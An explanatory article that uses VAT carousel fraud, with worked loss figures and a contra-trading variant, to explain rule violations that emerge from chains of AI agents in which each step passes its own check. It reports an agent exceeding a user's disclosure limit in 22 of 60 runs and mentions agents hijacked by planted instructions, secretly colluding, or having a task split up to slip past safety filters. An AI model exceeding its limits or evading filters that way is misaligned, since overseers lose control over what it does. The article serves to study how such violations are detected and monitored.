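# Violations that arise from chains of compliant AI agents, and what VAT carousel fraud shows about catching them

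## How VAT is collected and how AI agents are chained together

A compositional violation happens when a chain of steps breaks a rule even though each step passed its own check. Tax authorities have known one version for decades. In VAT carousel fraud, each invoice looks valid to whoever examines it, but the treasury still refunds tax it never received. When companies link AI agents so that each works on the previous one's output, the chain can exceed a spending limit or skip a compulsory review in the same way.

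### An honest chain

Value added tax (VAT) is a tax on what households consume, which businesses collect in stages up to the final sale. More than 170 countries have one, according to *Consumption Tax Trends 2024*, a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and it brings in about a fifth of all tax revenue. The United States is the only one of the OECD's 38 members without a VAT.

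Collection in stages means that a business charges VAT whenever it sells, whether the customer is a household or another business. Businesses are not meant to bear the tax themselves, so each one deducts the VAT it paid to its suppliers (its input tax) from the VAT it charged its customers (its output tax) and pays the difference to the tax authority. To claim the deduction, it needs a valid invoice from the supplier showing the amount of VAT, which is why economists call this the invoice-credit method. Every OECD country with a VAT now uses it. Japan was the last to adopt it, in October 2023, and had previously calculated each firm's tax from the firm's accounts rather than from individual invoices.

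In a simplified example with a 20% VAT rate, a producer with no taxed purchases of its own sells goods to a wholesaler for 100 plus 20 of VAT. The wholesaler sells them to a retailer for 150 plus 30 of VAT, and the retailer sells them to a household for 200 plus 40.

| Business | Price before VAT | Output tax | Input tax | Sent to the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
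| Wholesaler | 150 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Retailer | 200 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 40 |

The treasury receives 40, which is 20% of the final price of 200. This holds for any prices. Write t for the rate and p₁, p₂, p₃ for the three prices, and the payments add up to

t·p₁ + t·(p₂ − p₁) + t·(p₃ − p₂) = t·p₃.

Every price except the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Keen and Smith (2007), in the IMF working paper *VAT Fraud and Evasion*, show the same result for a chain of two firms and compare it with a retail sales tax. A 20% tax charged only on the final sale would raise the same amount, but the government would receive it later.

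Each minus is a deduction that one business claims, and the matching plus is a payment that a different business owes. The total is right only if the deduction is claimed and the payment is made.

A sales tax collected only at the till would raise the same amount as VAT. The main reason to collect in stages is that less revenue is lost when one business doesn't pay. If the retailer in the example pays nothing, a sales tax loses all 40, whereas VAT loses 10 because the other 30 was collected earlier. VAT also corrects some evasion automatically. If the producer sells off the books, with no VAT and no invoice, the wholesaler has nothing to deduct and owes the full 30, so the treasury still collects 40.

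Features like these gave VAT a reputation as a tax that enforces itself, because buyers want proper invoices and so keep sellers honest. Keen and Smith grant that this is partly true, but point out that a buyer only wants an invoice the authorities will accept. Unless the law adds some special requirement, the buyer has no reason to care whether the seller passed the tax on to the government. The self-correction also works only when the tax is missing from the paperwork. If the producer puts 20 of VAT on the invoice and keeps it, the wholesaler still deducts the full amount, and nobody further down the chain makes up the loss. Keen and Smith quote an older description of the VAT invoice, by the economist Richard Bird, as "a check written on the government".

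### Exports and refunds

In the honest chain deductions only reduce what a business owes. With exports they can exceed it, and then the treasury pays the business.

By international convention, goods bear the VAT of the country where people consume them, so the exporting country has to remove its VAT and the importing country adds its own. Exporting countries usually do this by zero-rating the sale, which means the exporter charges VAT at 0% but can still reclaim its input tax. Some European Union countries also zero-rate certain domestic sales. The customer pays no VAT on these sales and the seller can deduct all its input tax, according to the European Union's *VAT rules and rates* page. An exempt seller also charges no VAT, but it cannot reclaim its input tax, so that tax stays in its costs.

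If an exporter takes the retailer's place, it buys the goods for 150 plus 30 of VAT and sells them abroad for 200 with no VAT. Its output tax is zero and its input tax is 30, so the treasury owes it 30. This refund equals the 20 the producer paid in plus the 10 the wholesaler paid in, so the goods leave the country free of domestic tax. As Keen and Smith note, the refund is not a subsidy to exporters. Other businesses can also claim refunds, such as a new firm that buys equipment before it has sold anything.

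The exporter holds one invoice, from the wholesaler, which shows 30 of VAT. But the wholesaler sent the treasury only 10. The other 20 came from the producer, which the exporter may never have dealt with and need not mention in its paperwork. To check whether the treasury had received the money it was about to refund, an official would have to follow the chain back to the beginning, and real chains are often longer than this one.

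There is rarely time for that. Slow refunds leave exporters out of pocket and in effect turn VAT into a tax on exports, while fast refunds give officials less chance to spot a false claim. Keen and Smith say every tax administration finds this balance hard to strike, and they suspect that Britain's commitment to prompt refunds contributed to its fraud problems in the 2000s. Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population–scale VAT networks*, treat the invoices between businesses as one network, which for Bulgaria had more than 300,000 members. They call zero-rating VAT's Achilles heel. Carousel fraud exploits this weakness by placing a trader early in the chain that charges VAT and disappears without paying it to the tax authority.

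### Agents and what they hand to each other

An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as calling software tools, writing files or sending messages to other agents. A pipeline is several agents working in sequence or by delegation, each using what earlier agents produced.

Insurers have been among the keener adopters. The American company AIG is building a pipeline for underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports how AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, described the design to investors. One agent may take in the application and extract the data, a second assess the risk against AIG's underwriting guidelines and a third compare the price with the company's targets, while a "collaboration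 agent" combines their output. The agents pass work to each other, and software called an orchestration layer coordinates them. Human underwriters stay, and AIG says it will be able to watch each agent and step in. The company was still testing the system at the time of the report, in May 2026. Zaffino had earlier described the agents as "companions" that could advise underwriters from past cases and challenge their decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026).

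The German insurer Allianz uses seven AI agents to process claims for food that spoils when storms cut the power in Australia. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a customer who has lost 250 Australian dollars' worth of food. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent handles data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent confirms that there was a storm, and a fraud agent looks for anything suspicious. A payout agent then sets the amount, and an audit agent reviews the process. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one, with human oversight still in place.

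The payout in this example is correct only if the earlier findings are. If the coverage agent was wrong about the policy, a correctly calculated amount goes to someone with no claim to it. An attestation is a statement by one agent that a check or approval has taken place, which later agents rely on. A pipeline of any length contains many attestations.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of the handovers in an invented but plausible pipeline for commercial underwriting. The first component reads the application and flags possible exceptions, meaning points on which the applicant departs from the insurer's guidelines, such as an expired certificate or a building whose floor area differs between two documents. Later components put the property details into a standard form, merge duplicate records of past losses, judge which discrepancies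 are big enough to matter, and close the flags that no longer apply. The last step is a gate, which tests a condition and routes the case according to the result. This gate counts the remaining exceptions, and if there are three or more, the case must go to a higher authority.

The gate uses the count it receives and doesn't recount from the application. Applications of this kind, as Kurady and colleagues describe them, arrive as bundles of emails, forms, loss records and inspection reports that no later stage reads in full, so each stage condenses what it received for the next. Similarly, an exporter's invoice states the VAT, 30, but omits the history that would show whether that figure is sound.

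### Local checks and global rules

A local check tests one step or transaction using only the information visible there. A global rule applies to the chain as a whole.

In VAT, the typical local check is whether a business that claims a deduction holds a valid invoice for the amount. An official can settle this with one document. The global rule is that the treasury should not refund tax that nobody paid. Whether that rule was broken depends on what several businesses did, perhaps months apart.

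Kurady and colleagues give an equally simple example with an AI agent. A company lets the agent buy office supplies, but the agent may not spend more than $100 on a single purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is under $100, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. It would be odd to single out the third purchase as the violation, since it was no different from the other two and would have been allowed had it come first.

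Companies have many rules of this second kind. Kurady and colleagues list referral thresholds, limits on who may decide what, and review requirements, all of which concern the trace, the complete ordered record of what a pipeline did. They argue that most available safeguards work on a single prompt, conversational turn or action. Their paper is conceptual and uses constructed examples, so it shows that this mismatch can cause harm but not how often it does.

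A compositional violation, then, has two conditions. Every step passes its local check, and the chain as a whole breaks a global rule.

This sets it apart from more familiar failures, in which at least one component does something it should not. With an ordinary bug, a component may use out-of-date data, or two processes may alter the same record at once, so that the result depends on which got there first. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted, for example in a document it reads, instead of its owner's. In secret collusion, agents coordinate on something their owners would forbid and conceal it. In each case, an investigator who examined the faulty component closely enough could in principle find the fault. In the office-supplies case, an investigator could examine every purchase closely and find no fault in any of them.

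The distinction between a compositional violation and a bug is less clear than Kurady and colleagues suggest. They class a missing recalculation as an ordinary design defect, but in their own example nothing adds up the day's spending, and their remedy is to add a check that does. A sceptic could say that the workflow was just badly designed. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the concept as long as it is clear who made the mistake. The agent kept to the limit that somebody was enforcing, while whoever assembled the workflow wrote a second limit into the policy and gave no step the job of applying it.

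Both conditions can hold whether or not anyone intended the violation. An attacker can meet them by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces that each get past a safety filter. Kurady and colleagues exclude such attacks from their definition and study only chains that go wrong in the ordinary course of work. Carousel fraud is also deliberate, and its culprit is the trader that charges the tax and disappears. But it resembles the blameless agent chain in what the checks can detect. When the refund claim arrives, the invoice behind it is in order, and the businesses between the vanished trader and the exporter may have no idea that anything is wrong.

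## How carousel fraud works, transaction by transaction

A carousel differs from the honest export chain in one payment. An early seller keeps the tax it collected instead of passing it to the tax authority, which still pays the exporter's refund.

The European Commission described the pattern in a 2004 report that Toma quotes in *VAT Carousel Fraud in the EU* (2014). A company in one EU country sells goods to a company in another. The buyer, known as the missing trader, resells the goods at home, collects VAT on the sale and disappears without paying it to the tax authority. Its customer, the broker, claims the VAT back. The broker can then sell the goods back to the first company, which is why the fraud is called a carousel. Fraudsters often put other companies, called buffers, between the missing trader and the broker to mislead investigators.

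### One loop in figures

Suppose B, C and D are companies in an EU country with a 20% VAT rate, and A is a company in another EU country. The goods are mobile phones and the prices are in euros. B is the missing trader, C is a buffer and D is the broker. EU countries zero-rate sales to businesses in other member countries, so A charges no VAT when it sells the phones to B, and D charges none when it sells them back to A.

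| Sale | Price before VAT | VAT on the invoice | Seller's correct settlement with the treasury | Actual settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1,000,000 | 0 | none | none |
| B to C | 950,000 | 190,000 | pays 190,000 | pays nothing |
| C to D | 960,000 | 192,000 | pays 2,000 | pays 2,000 |
| D to A | 1,000,000 | 0 | receives 192,000 | receives 192,000 |
| Treasury's balance | | | 0 | −190,000 |

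Because B pays nothing, the treasury collects 2,000 from C, refunds 192,000 to D and loses 190,000. If B had paid, the treasury would have ended at zero, as in the honest export chain.

That is the VAT on B's invoice, and it would be the loss whatever C had charged. Write t for the tax rate, b for B's price and c for C's price. C pays in t·(c − b) and D takes out t·c, which leaves the treasury with

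t·(c − b) − t·c = −t·b.

C's price cancels, just as the intermediate prices did in the honest chain.

The companies divide the 190,000 between them through the prices they charge each other.

| Company | Pays its supplier | Receives from its customer | Settles with the treasury | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000,000 | 1,140,000 | 0 | 140,000 |
| C | 1,140,000 | 1,152,000 | pays 2,000 | 10,000 |
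| D | 1,152,000 | 1,000,000 | receives 192,000 | 40,000 |

A sells the phones for 1,000,000 and buys them back for the same amount, so it breaks even. The three gains total 190,000, all of it public money.

B's price is the odd one in the chain. B buys for 1,000,000 and sells for 950,000. An honest trader would lose 50,000 this way, but B still profits because it keeps the VAT it collects. It could sell for as little as about 833,000 before it lost money. According to Toma, the first domestic sale in a carousel is usually priced below what the missing trader paid abroad, and the participants normally share the unpaid tax. In this loop, B shares the tax through its 50,000 discount, which becomes the combined profit of C and D.

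After the last sale, A has the phones again, at the price it started from. Ten rounds with the same phones would cost the treasury 1.9 million. *What is VAT fraud?*, guidance from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, describes a similar loop with two buffers instead of one. It adds that the next round normally uses different companies, though one or more may reappear.

### What a tax officer could check that day

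When A sells to B, an officer in A's country can check that B has a valid VAT number and that the phones left the country, and both are true. In its own country, B must record VAT on goods it buys from abroad, here 200,000, but it may deduct the same amount at once, so the purchase leaves no tax to collect. Toma describes a missing trader that is properly registered and makes both entries correctly.

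B invoices C for 950,000 plus 190,000 VAT. The VAT number is genuine, and the rate and arithmetic are correct. B owes the treasury the 190,000, but the payment isn't due yet. An officer who had both of B's invoices would notice that B was reselling at a loss. That loss is the closest thing to a clue in any single company's papers, but it is weak evidence, because honest businesses also sell stock below cost when they need cash. C sees only the second invoice, and the price looks good.

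C's books would pass a full audit. C charged D 192,000 in VAT, declared it, deducted the 190,000 on B's invoice and paid the difference. A legitimate wholesaler would have done the same, and C may well be legitimate.

The officer who handles D's claim has the most reason to be careful, because this is where money leaves the treasury. The officer can ask for C's invoice, the bank transfer that paid it and the transport papers for the export, and can open the boxes. D did pay C 192,000 in VAT, and a further check would show that C declared that amount. Nothing is wrong until the next step back, from C to B, and D's papers needn't mention B.

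Opening the boxes helps catch a ring that fakes its shipments, but not one that ships real phones. VATupdate's *EPPO uncovers €100 million VAT fraud in multi-country operation* (2025) reports that in Supernova, an investigation into a suspected €100 million VAT fraud with smartphones and other electronics, investigators found boxes filled with stones to simulate the shipments.

### Why the refund goes out first

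B's default becomes visible late. Toma describes a missing trader as one that fails to pay when its periodic VAT return is due, or when it should file its annual return. Until then, it owes tax as any business does between returns.

Suppose all four sales take place in the first week of January, B files quarterly and D files monthly. Such a difference is common, because businesses that regularly claim refunds want their money sooner. Britain, for example, lets them file monthly for that reason. D's claim reaches the tax office in February, but B's return for the same week isn't due until after the end of March. An officer who traces D's claim back to B in February will therefore find that B hasn't yet defaulted.

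Even in April, the tax authority can't be sure that B is a fraud, because the first sign is a missing return or an unpaid bill, and many struggling businesses have those too. By the time someone visits, B has gone. Toma calls it a "paper company", whose records lead to nobody or to people who don't exist. The treasury therefore has a valid debt but no one to collect it from.

The fraud can work even if B and D file on the same day. The tax office might then learn of B's default before it paid D, but nothing in D's file would connect it to B's, since D's supplier was C. This missing link and a gap between filing dates each protect the fraud, and a ring usually has both.

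B breaks the law at the latest when the 190,000 falls due and it doesn't pay. So every link in a carousel is compliant only at the moment of checking, and in some countries that isn't true even then. Under Italian law, Toma explains, the missing trader commits an offence as soon as it issues the invoice, which happens in the second of the four transactions. This applies even if the phones exist, because the seller named on the invoice is a sham, and Italian law treats a sale by a sham seller as one that never happened. The broker commits a separate offence when it files a return that deducts the tax on such an invoice. Each offence carries between eighteen months and six years in prison. An officer who examined B's invoice on the day it was issued would still find nothing wrong with it, because the invoice doesn't show that B is a sham.

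### Variants

Lawyers and investigators usually class carousels as a kind of missing trader intra-Community (MTIC) fraud, where "intra-Community" is the EU's term for trade between its member countries. The simplest kind of MTIC fraud is acquisition fraud, in which, as HMRC explains, the goods end up with a consumer instead of going round. If D sold the phones to households at home for 1,000,000 plus 200,000 of VAT, it would owe the treasury 8,000 and C would owe 2,000 as before. The treasury would receive 10,000 instead of the 200,000 that households had paid, leaving it short by the same 190,000, but it wouldn't have paid anything out. Acquisition fraud can also grow only as fast as people buy phones, while a carousel needs no consumers and can send the same goods round as often as the ring can find new companies to play B.

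The goods don't have to come back to A. In an open carousel, D sells to some other foreign company. *D2.1 EU CYBER VAT Criminological analysis* (2025) distinguishes this from the closed carousel, which it treats as the standard case. The treasury loses the same amount either way, because B's unpaid tax and D's refund don't depend on who buys the phones last. "More fragmented linear fraud schemes" are replacing the traditional carousel, according to the 2024 report of the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), the EU body that prosecutes crimes against the EU's finances (quoted in VATCalc's *EU VAT fraud accounts for half all €25bn budget losses*).

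Adding more buffers doesn't change the loss either. Each one pays VAT on its own margin, and the next company deducts that VAT, so the loss is still the tax on B's invoice. The ring lets each buffer keep a small profit, 10,000 in C's case. In return, the ring gets one more company, with its books in order, whose accounts an investigator starting from D's claim has to obtain and read before reaching B.

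A broker can hide its refund claim by contra-trading. Claiming 192,000 every month risks an inspection, so in the same period D also buys a different consignment abroad without VAT and sells it at home to another company, E, for 960,000 plus 192,000 of VAT. The 192,000 of output tax on this second consignment cancels the 192,000 of input tax on the first, so D's return comes to zero and it claims no refund.

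E then exports the second consignment and claims a refund of 192,000. If an officer traces E's goods back, the trail leads to D, which is still in business, filed on time and declared all its output tax. Even the full history of those goods contains no missing trader. The treasury has still lost 190,000, because it paid 192,000 to E and received 2,000 from C and nothing from D. Only D's tax return connects the two consignments, so to find the cause of the loss, the officer would have to look at what else D bought that month and follow those phones through C to B. British officials encountered this technique in the mid-2000s, when they had started to examine brokers' claims more closely.

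### From phones to carbon allowances and fuel

The early British cases mostly involved mobile phones and computer chips, which are valuable for their size. A van can therefore carry a million euros' worth across a border cheaply and bring it back the next week.

Around 2008, rings moved into carbon allowances, which are permits to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide under the EU's emissions trading system. Allowances exist only as entries in an electronic register, so traders could buy them abroad without VAT, resell them with VAT and export them again within a day, with no physical goods for an inspector to check. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that the fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in eighteen months and accounted for up to 90% of allowance trading in some countries. Several governments changed how VAT applied to allowances in response. Europol warned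 that the fraud might spread to gas and electricity, since both are also traded on paper many times before anyone uses them.

Fuel is prominent in the cases of 2026. In June, according to EPPO's *Investigation Water into Wine* (2026), police arrested 11 people in Germany, Poland and Latvia over a suspected VAT fraud on diesel, and officers carried out more than 100 searches. The suspects are thought to have distributed chemically modified products known as "designer fuels". Eurojust, the agency that coordinates prosecutors across the EU, reports in *Authorities target EUR 153 million VAT fraud scheme* (2026) that another 19 people were arrested in three countries over VAT on fuel sales. These cases may not be carousels, since VAT fraud on fuel can use other methods.

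Carousel fraud in phones and electronics never stopped, and the largest case of the year, Operation Hermes, concerns mobile phones and other devices. On October 7, 2026, investigators searched more than 300 places in eight countries, and the authorities detained 62 suspects, 39 of them in Portugal, 20 in Spain and three in Italy. The estimated tax loss is at least €410 million, according to EPPO's account as reported in Mobile News' *62 detained in €410m mobile phone VAT fraud investigation*. Judges ordered the seizure of up to €310 million in bank accounts, company shares, property, vehicles, cash and gold coins.

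EPPO's allegations in Hermes, which no court has yet tested, closely follow the worked example. EPPO says that goods passed through chains in which missing traders disappeared without paying tax while other companies claimed refunds. But it suspects two criminal groups, which it says shared companies, goods and logistics services and laundered money through each other's businesses. Some of the people and methods also overlap with two earlier EPPO investigations, Admiral and Moby Dick, and one suspect allegedly moved to Portugal after Swedish investigators looked into his VAT affairs. If the allegations are right, shutting down individual companies did little lasting damage to the people behind them.

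Two smaller cases from the same year involved ordinary goods. In May, EPPO announced seven arrests in Italy over a suspected €78 million fraud in the wholesale trade of hygiene products and electronics (*Investigation Nebula*, 2026). In August, five people were arrested in Czechia over a suspected fraud involving AirPods (The Brussels Times, *€20 million VAT fraud linked to wireless earbuds exposed in EU-wide probe*, 2026). Investigators believe the group used shell companies to simulate cross-border trade and reclaimed VAT in Germany that nobody had declared or paid there. They date the €20 million of damage to 2019 to 2023, so the arrests came about three years after the last of it.

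### How much it costs

The losses can only be estimated, because the companies that caused them filed no honest returns. The European Commission's figure in 2026 came from a study it had commissioned, Poniatowski, Śmietanka and Skowronek's *VAT compliance gap due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) fraud* (2024). The study estimates that the EU lost an average of €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year to this fraud between 2010 and 2023, according to the summary by WIFO, an Austrian research institute that took part. That is 9.3% to 24.1% of the VAT compliance gap, the difference between the VAT legally due and the VAT governments collect.

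Trade between two EU countries should appear in the statistics twice, once as goods leaving and once as goods arriving. If A reports a shipment to B, and B vanishes without reporting its arrival, the two countries' figures disagree. The researchers compared these paired figures, known as mirror statistics, and analysed them with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. In the first phase of the study, Poniatowski, Śmietanka and colleagues (2024) had recommended this approach as the most suitable one that uses public data. They acknowledged its central assumption, that every fraudulent transaction eventually leaves a trace in the trade figures.

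That assumption could fail in either direction. If a missing trader reported its purchases and skipped only the VAT, the two sets of figures would still agree. Honest firms routinely produce mismatches, for instance by recording a shipment late or at a different value. The data also cover only goods, according to CASE, the Warsaw research centre that led the work, so a new fraud in something like carbon allowances wouldn't show up. However, WIFO reports that the patterns often matched known fraud cases and what tax officials with access to individual companies' data had seen. Given this mixed evidence, it seems fair that the top of the range is more than two and a half times the bottom.

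Public statements tend to give only the top of the range. The European Commission's *Member States move ahead with Commission proposal to reinforce data sharing* (2026) says that carousel fraud costs "up to €32.8 billion" a year, but that figure covers all missing trader fraud. A Commission official's slides from the same month, *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud* (Peeters, 2026), give the range as €12–32 billion.

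Older figures are much higher. VATupdate's *Proposal for an amendment to Council Regulation on administrative cooperation* (2023) repeats an estimate, credited to Europol, of about €50 billion a year. It puts all EU VAT losses in 2020, including tax lost to weak administration, at €93 billion, so missing traders would have accounted for more than half of the total. VATCalc's *EU assesses Missing Trader VAT fraud* mentions estimates as high as €100 billion, but also gives €61 billion as the entire VAT gap in 2021. These two figures can't both be right for the same year.

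Van der Hel-van Dijk and Griffioen (2025) argue in *Intra-Community VAT Fraud* that the customary estimate of €50–60 billion is structurally too high but has continued to shape policy. They also think the true figure should be falling, given how many countermeasures governments have introduced. The Commission's study supports their view that the estimate is too high, but offers little support for a decline. It found losses roughly stable as a share of VAT revenue between 2010 and 2023, at 0.9–1.4% on the low estimates and 2.3–3.4% on the high ones, with peaks in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The Commission has since paid for a revision of the method, scheduled to finish at the end of October 2026 (Robaszewski, 2026, *MTIC Gap 2026*).

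## Why checking each step cannot reveal the violation

A tax officer could audit the buffer in a carousel for a month and find nothing, because the company's records would be the same if there were no fraud. The same problem arises whenever a check covers only one part of a chain.

### Two chains that look the same

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) makes this argument for AI agents in a company whose departments keep separate records. In its example, the research department has a secret project called Titan. The department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module, which is allowed. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email to customers about the improvement. A confidentiality agreement forbids any mention of Titan outside the company, but only the research department has a record of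 this.

The proof starts with a chain that breaks a company-wide rule even though every action passed the local check. It then compares one agent in that chain, here the marketing agent, with the same agent in a second chain. The agent has the same records, receives the same message and writes the same email, but the second chain breaks no rule, perhaps because Titan is already on sale. A check confined to the marketing agent's records gets identical input in both cases, so it must either block both emails, including the harmless one, or allow both, including the leak. A check that decides partly at random does no better, since it blocks both emails with the same probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the check works, so a more capable model in the same position has the same problem.

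Wu and Gong take it for granted that the harmless chain exists. That needs showing each time, because if every chain containing a certain action broke the rule, a local check could simply ban the action. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) makes the condition explicit in a general lemma. Let ρ(X) be what an observer can see of a state X, and let P(X) be 1 if the state has some property and 0 if it doesn't. If there are two states with

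ρ(X⁺) = ρ(X⁻), but P(X⁺) = 1 and P(X⁻) = 0,

then nobody can work out P from ρ alone.

Such a pair is easy to find for the carousel. In one chain, B, the missing trader, pays the €190,000 of VAT it owes, and in the other B keeps it. C, the buffer, has the same purchase invoice, bank transfer, sales invoice and VAT return in both. To stop every such fraud using only C's papers, an authority would have to refuse the deduction to honest wholesalers as well.

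An officer therefore cannot be certain of fraud from C's records alone, but may still have grounds to suspect it. If fraudulent chains offer unusually good prices more often than honest ones, a low price on C's purchase invoice is some evidence of fraud, and the officer might reasonably look further. The suspicion will sometimes be wrong, and the officer can only find out by checking someone else's records.

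### Safe alone, unsafe together

Even if an auditor knew everything about each agent, including all that it could ever do, certifying the agents one at a time would not be enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows this with an example that has only three elements.

The model consists of capabilities and rules, and each rule makes another capability available when certain capabilities are all present. In the example, capabilities u₁ and u₂ together enable f, which is forbidden. One agent has only u₁ and the other has only u₂, so neither can reach f, but a pipeline with both agents can. For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the records.

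Spera calls everything reachable from a set of capabilities A its closure, cl(A). To compute it, start with A, add the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. Here

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, so here two safe sets have an unsafe union. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single condition, because anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the two sets.

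A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. The two in the example are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. Under the coalition criterion, a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

The size of these sets determines how many agents an auditor has to examine together. Spera's companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), describes a billing agent and a payment agent at a telecoms company that are safe separately but unsafe together. It also states that every pair of agents is safe, which can't be right, since these two are an unsafe pair. Testing agents in pairs would have caught this case, but it would miss a forbidden capability that needs three others, each held by a different agent.

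Applying the criterion only requires pooling the agents' capabilities and computing one closure, not listing all the minimal unsafe sets. Spera's algorithm computes the closure in time proportional to n + m·k, for n capabilities and m rules with at most k conditions each. Writing down the rules is harder, because if nobody has noticed that two tools can be combined in some way, the closure won't include the result.

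To see how common joint dependencies are, Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. Of these, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities together, with a share of 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. TaskBench came with labels showing which tools depend on which, but for ToolBench a program inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand. The two people agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't establish how often the program was right, and Spera accepts that it may have over- or undercounted. Planned repeats on two other collections had not been completed when the paper appeared. The 42.6% also counts dependencies of every kind, most of them presumably harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.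 It shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in tool use, but not how often that structure leads to anything forbidden.

The mathematics is old, as Spera says. Rules of the form "if all of these, then that" are Horn clauses, which logicians and computer scientists have studied for decades. Petri nets, diagrams in which a step can occur once all its inputs are present, can fail in the same way when combined. Security engineers have long known that an attacker can gain forbidden access by combining permissions that are harmless separately, a form of privilege escalation. Spera proves in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) that the whole framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a database query language. These links to established work should, if anything, increase confidence in the theorem.

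Spera's paper also wrongly claims that the gain from acquiring capabilities is submodular, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-element example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, u₁ alone adds one capability and u₂ alone adds one, so submodularity would allow both together to add at most two. They add three, because having both also yields f.

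The paper uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy method, which always takes whatever adds most at each step, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlocked 100 further capabilities, while w₁ and w₂ each unlocked one. If it could choose only two, the greedy method would take w₁ and w₂ and gain 4, while u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. The greedy guarantees are therefore unreliable, including the one offered for defending a system against an attacker who adds new rules. The theorem about unsafe unions is unaffected because it doesn't depend on submodularity.

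A set of capabilities also can't represent amounts. The office-supplies agent that spent $270 against a daily limit of $250 had the same capability, buying, after both its second and third purchases. Carousel fraud involves amounts too, so the rule against it has to be written as a sum.

### The carousel's rule as a balance

For a sale s from one business to another, let P(s) be the VAT that the seller has settled with the treasury on that sale, either in cash or by setting valid input tax against it. Let R(s) be the VAT on the same sale that the buyer has deducted or received as a refund. The global rule is

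R(s) ≤ P(s).

The treasury's balance on a chain is the sum of P(s) − R(s) over all sales in the chain. A household can't deduct anything, so R is zero on a sale to a household, and that sale is where an honest chain produces revenue.

In the worked carousel, R and P are equal on C's sale to D, the broker. On B's sale to C, R is €190,000 and P is zero, so that sale breaks the rule, even though the money leaves the treasury two steps later, as D's refund. Checking each sale against the rule also catches more than checking the chain's total. In acquisition fraud, where the goods end up with households, the treasury still receives some money overall, but B's sale to C breaks the rule by the same amount.

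R(s) is in the buyer's VAT return, while P(s) is in the seller's return and payment record. The invoice, which is what officials usually inspect, contains neither. It gives a third figure, the tax charged, which can be written T(s). An officer who examines the buyer tests whether R(s) ≤ T(s), and one who examines the seller tests whether T(s) ≤ P(s). If both hold, then

R(s) ≤ T(s) ≤ P(s),

and the global rule follows. Two local checks would therefore be enough, provided that both parties recorded the same T(s) and that officials completed both checks before paying any money out. In a carousel, the refund usually goes out before the seller's check can fail.

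Kurady and colleagues find a similar split in agent pipelines. One step applies a limit to a total that isn't final yet, and a later step changes the total without having the limit. Both steps work correctly, but neither has both the limit and the final total.

### What a monitor can enforce

Software can enforce such rules while a chain is running. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the standard account of which rules a monitor can enforce. The paper considers monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule, as firewalls and many access controls do. These monitors can enforce only rules that meet three conditions: each run can be judged without looking at other runs, nothing that happens later can undo a breach, and a breach shows up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

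A ban on sending messages after reading a file is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by remembering only whether the program has read a file. A guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually get the service isn't a safety property, because at any moment the service might still come. Adding a deadline in seconds makes a breach visible, but Schneider points out that a monitor still can't prevent it, since halting the program doesn't stop the clock.

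B's duty to pay its VAT by a certain date has this last form. The authority can detect a missed payment afterwards, but it has no action to block beforehand. It could block a refund under the rule "no refund until the tax is paid", because it controls the refund. A monitor with both B's payment record and the later refund claims could enforce that rule, but honest exporters would also have to wait for their suppliers' payment deadlines.

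A monitor that keeps a running total can also enforce the daily spending limit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitor on an agent that shared calendar information. Each disclosure was permitted, but the user had agreed to only a limited total. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that tracked the cumulative amount, it never did, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total even without a guard, so how often the weakness matters depends on the agent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same principle to the order of an agent's actions. Its software tests each proposed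 tool call against the trace so far, and the paper proves that adding a call that passes keeps a compliant trace compliant.

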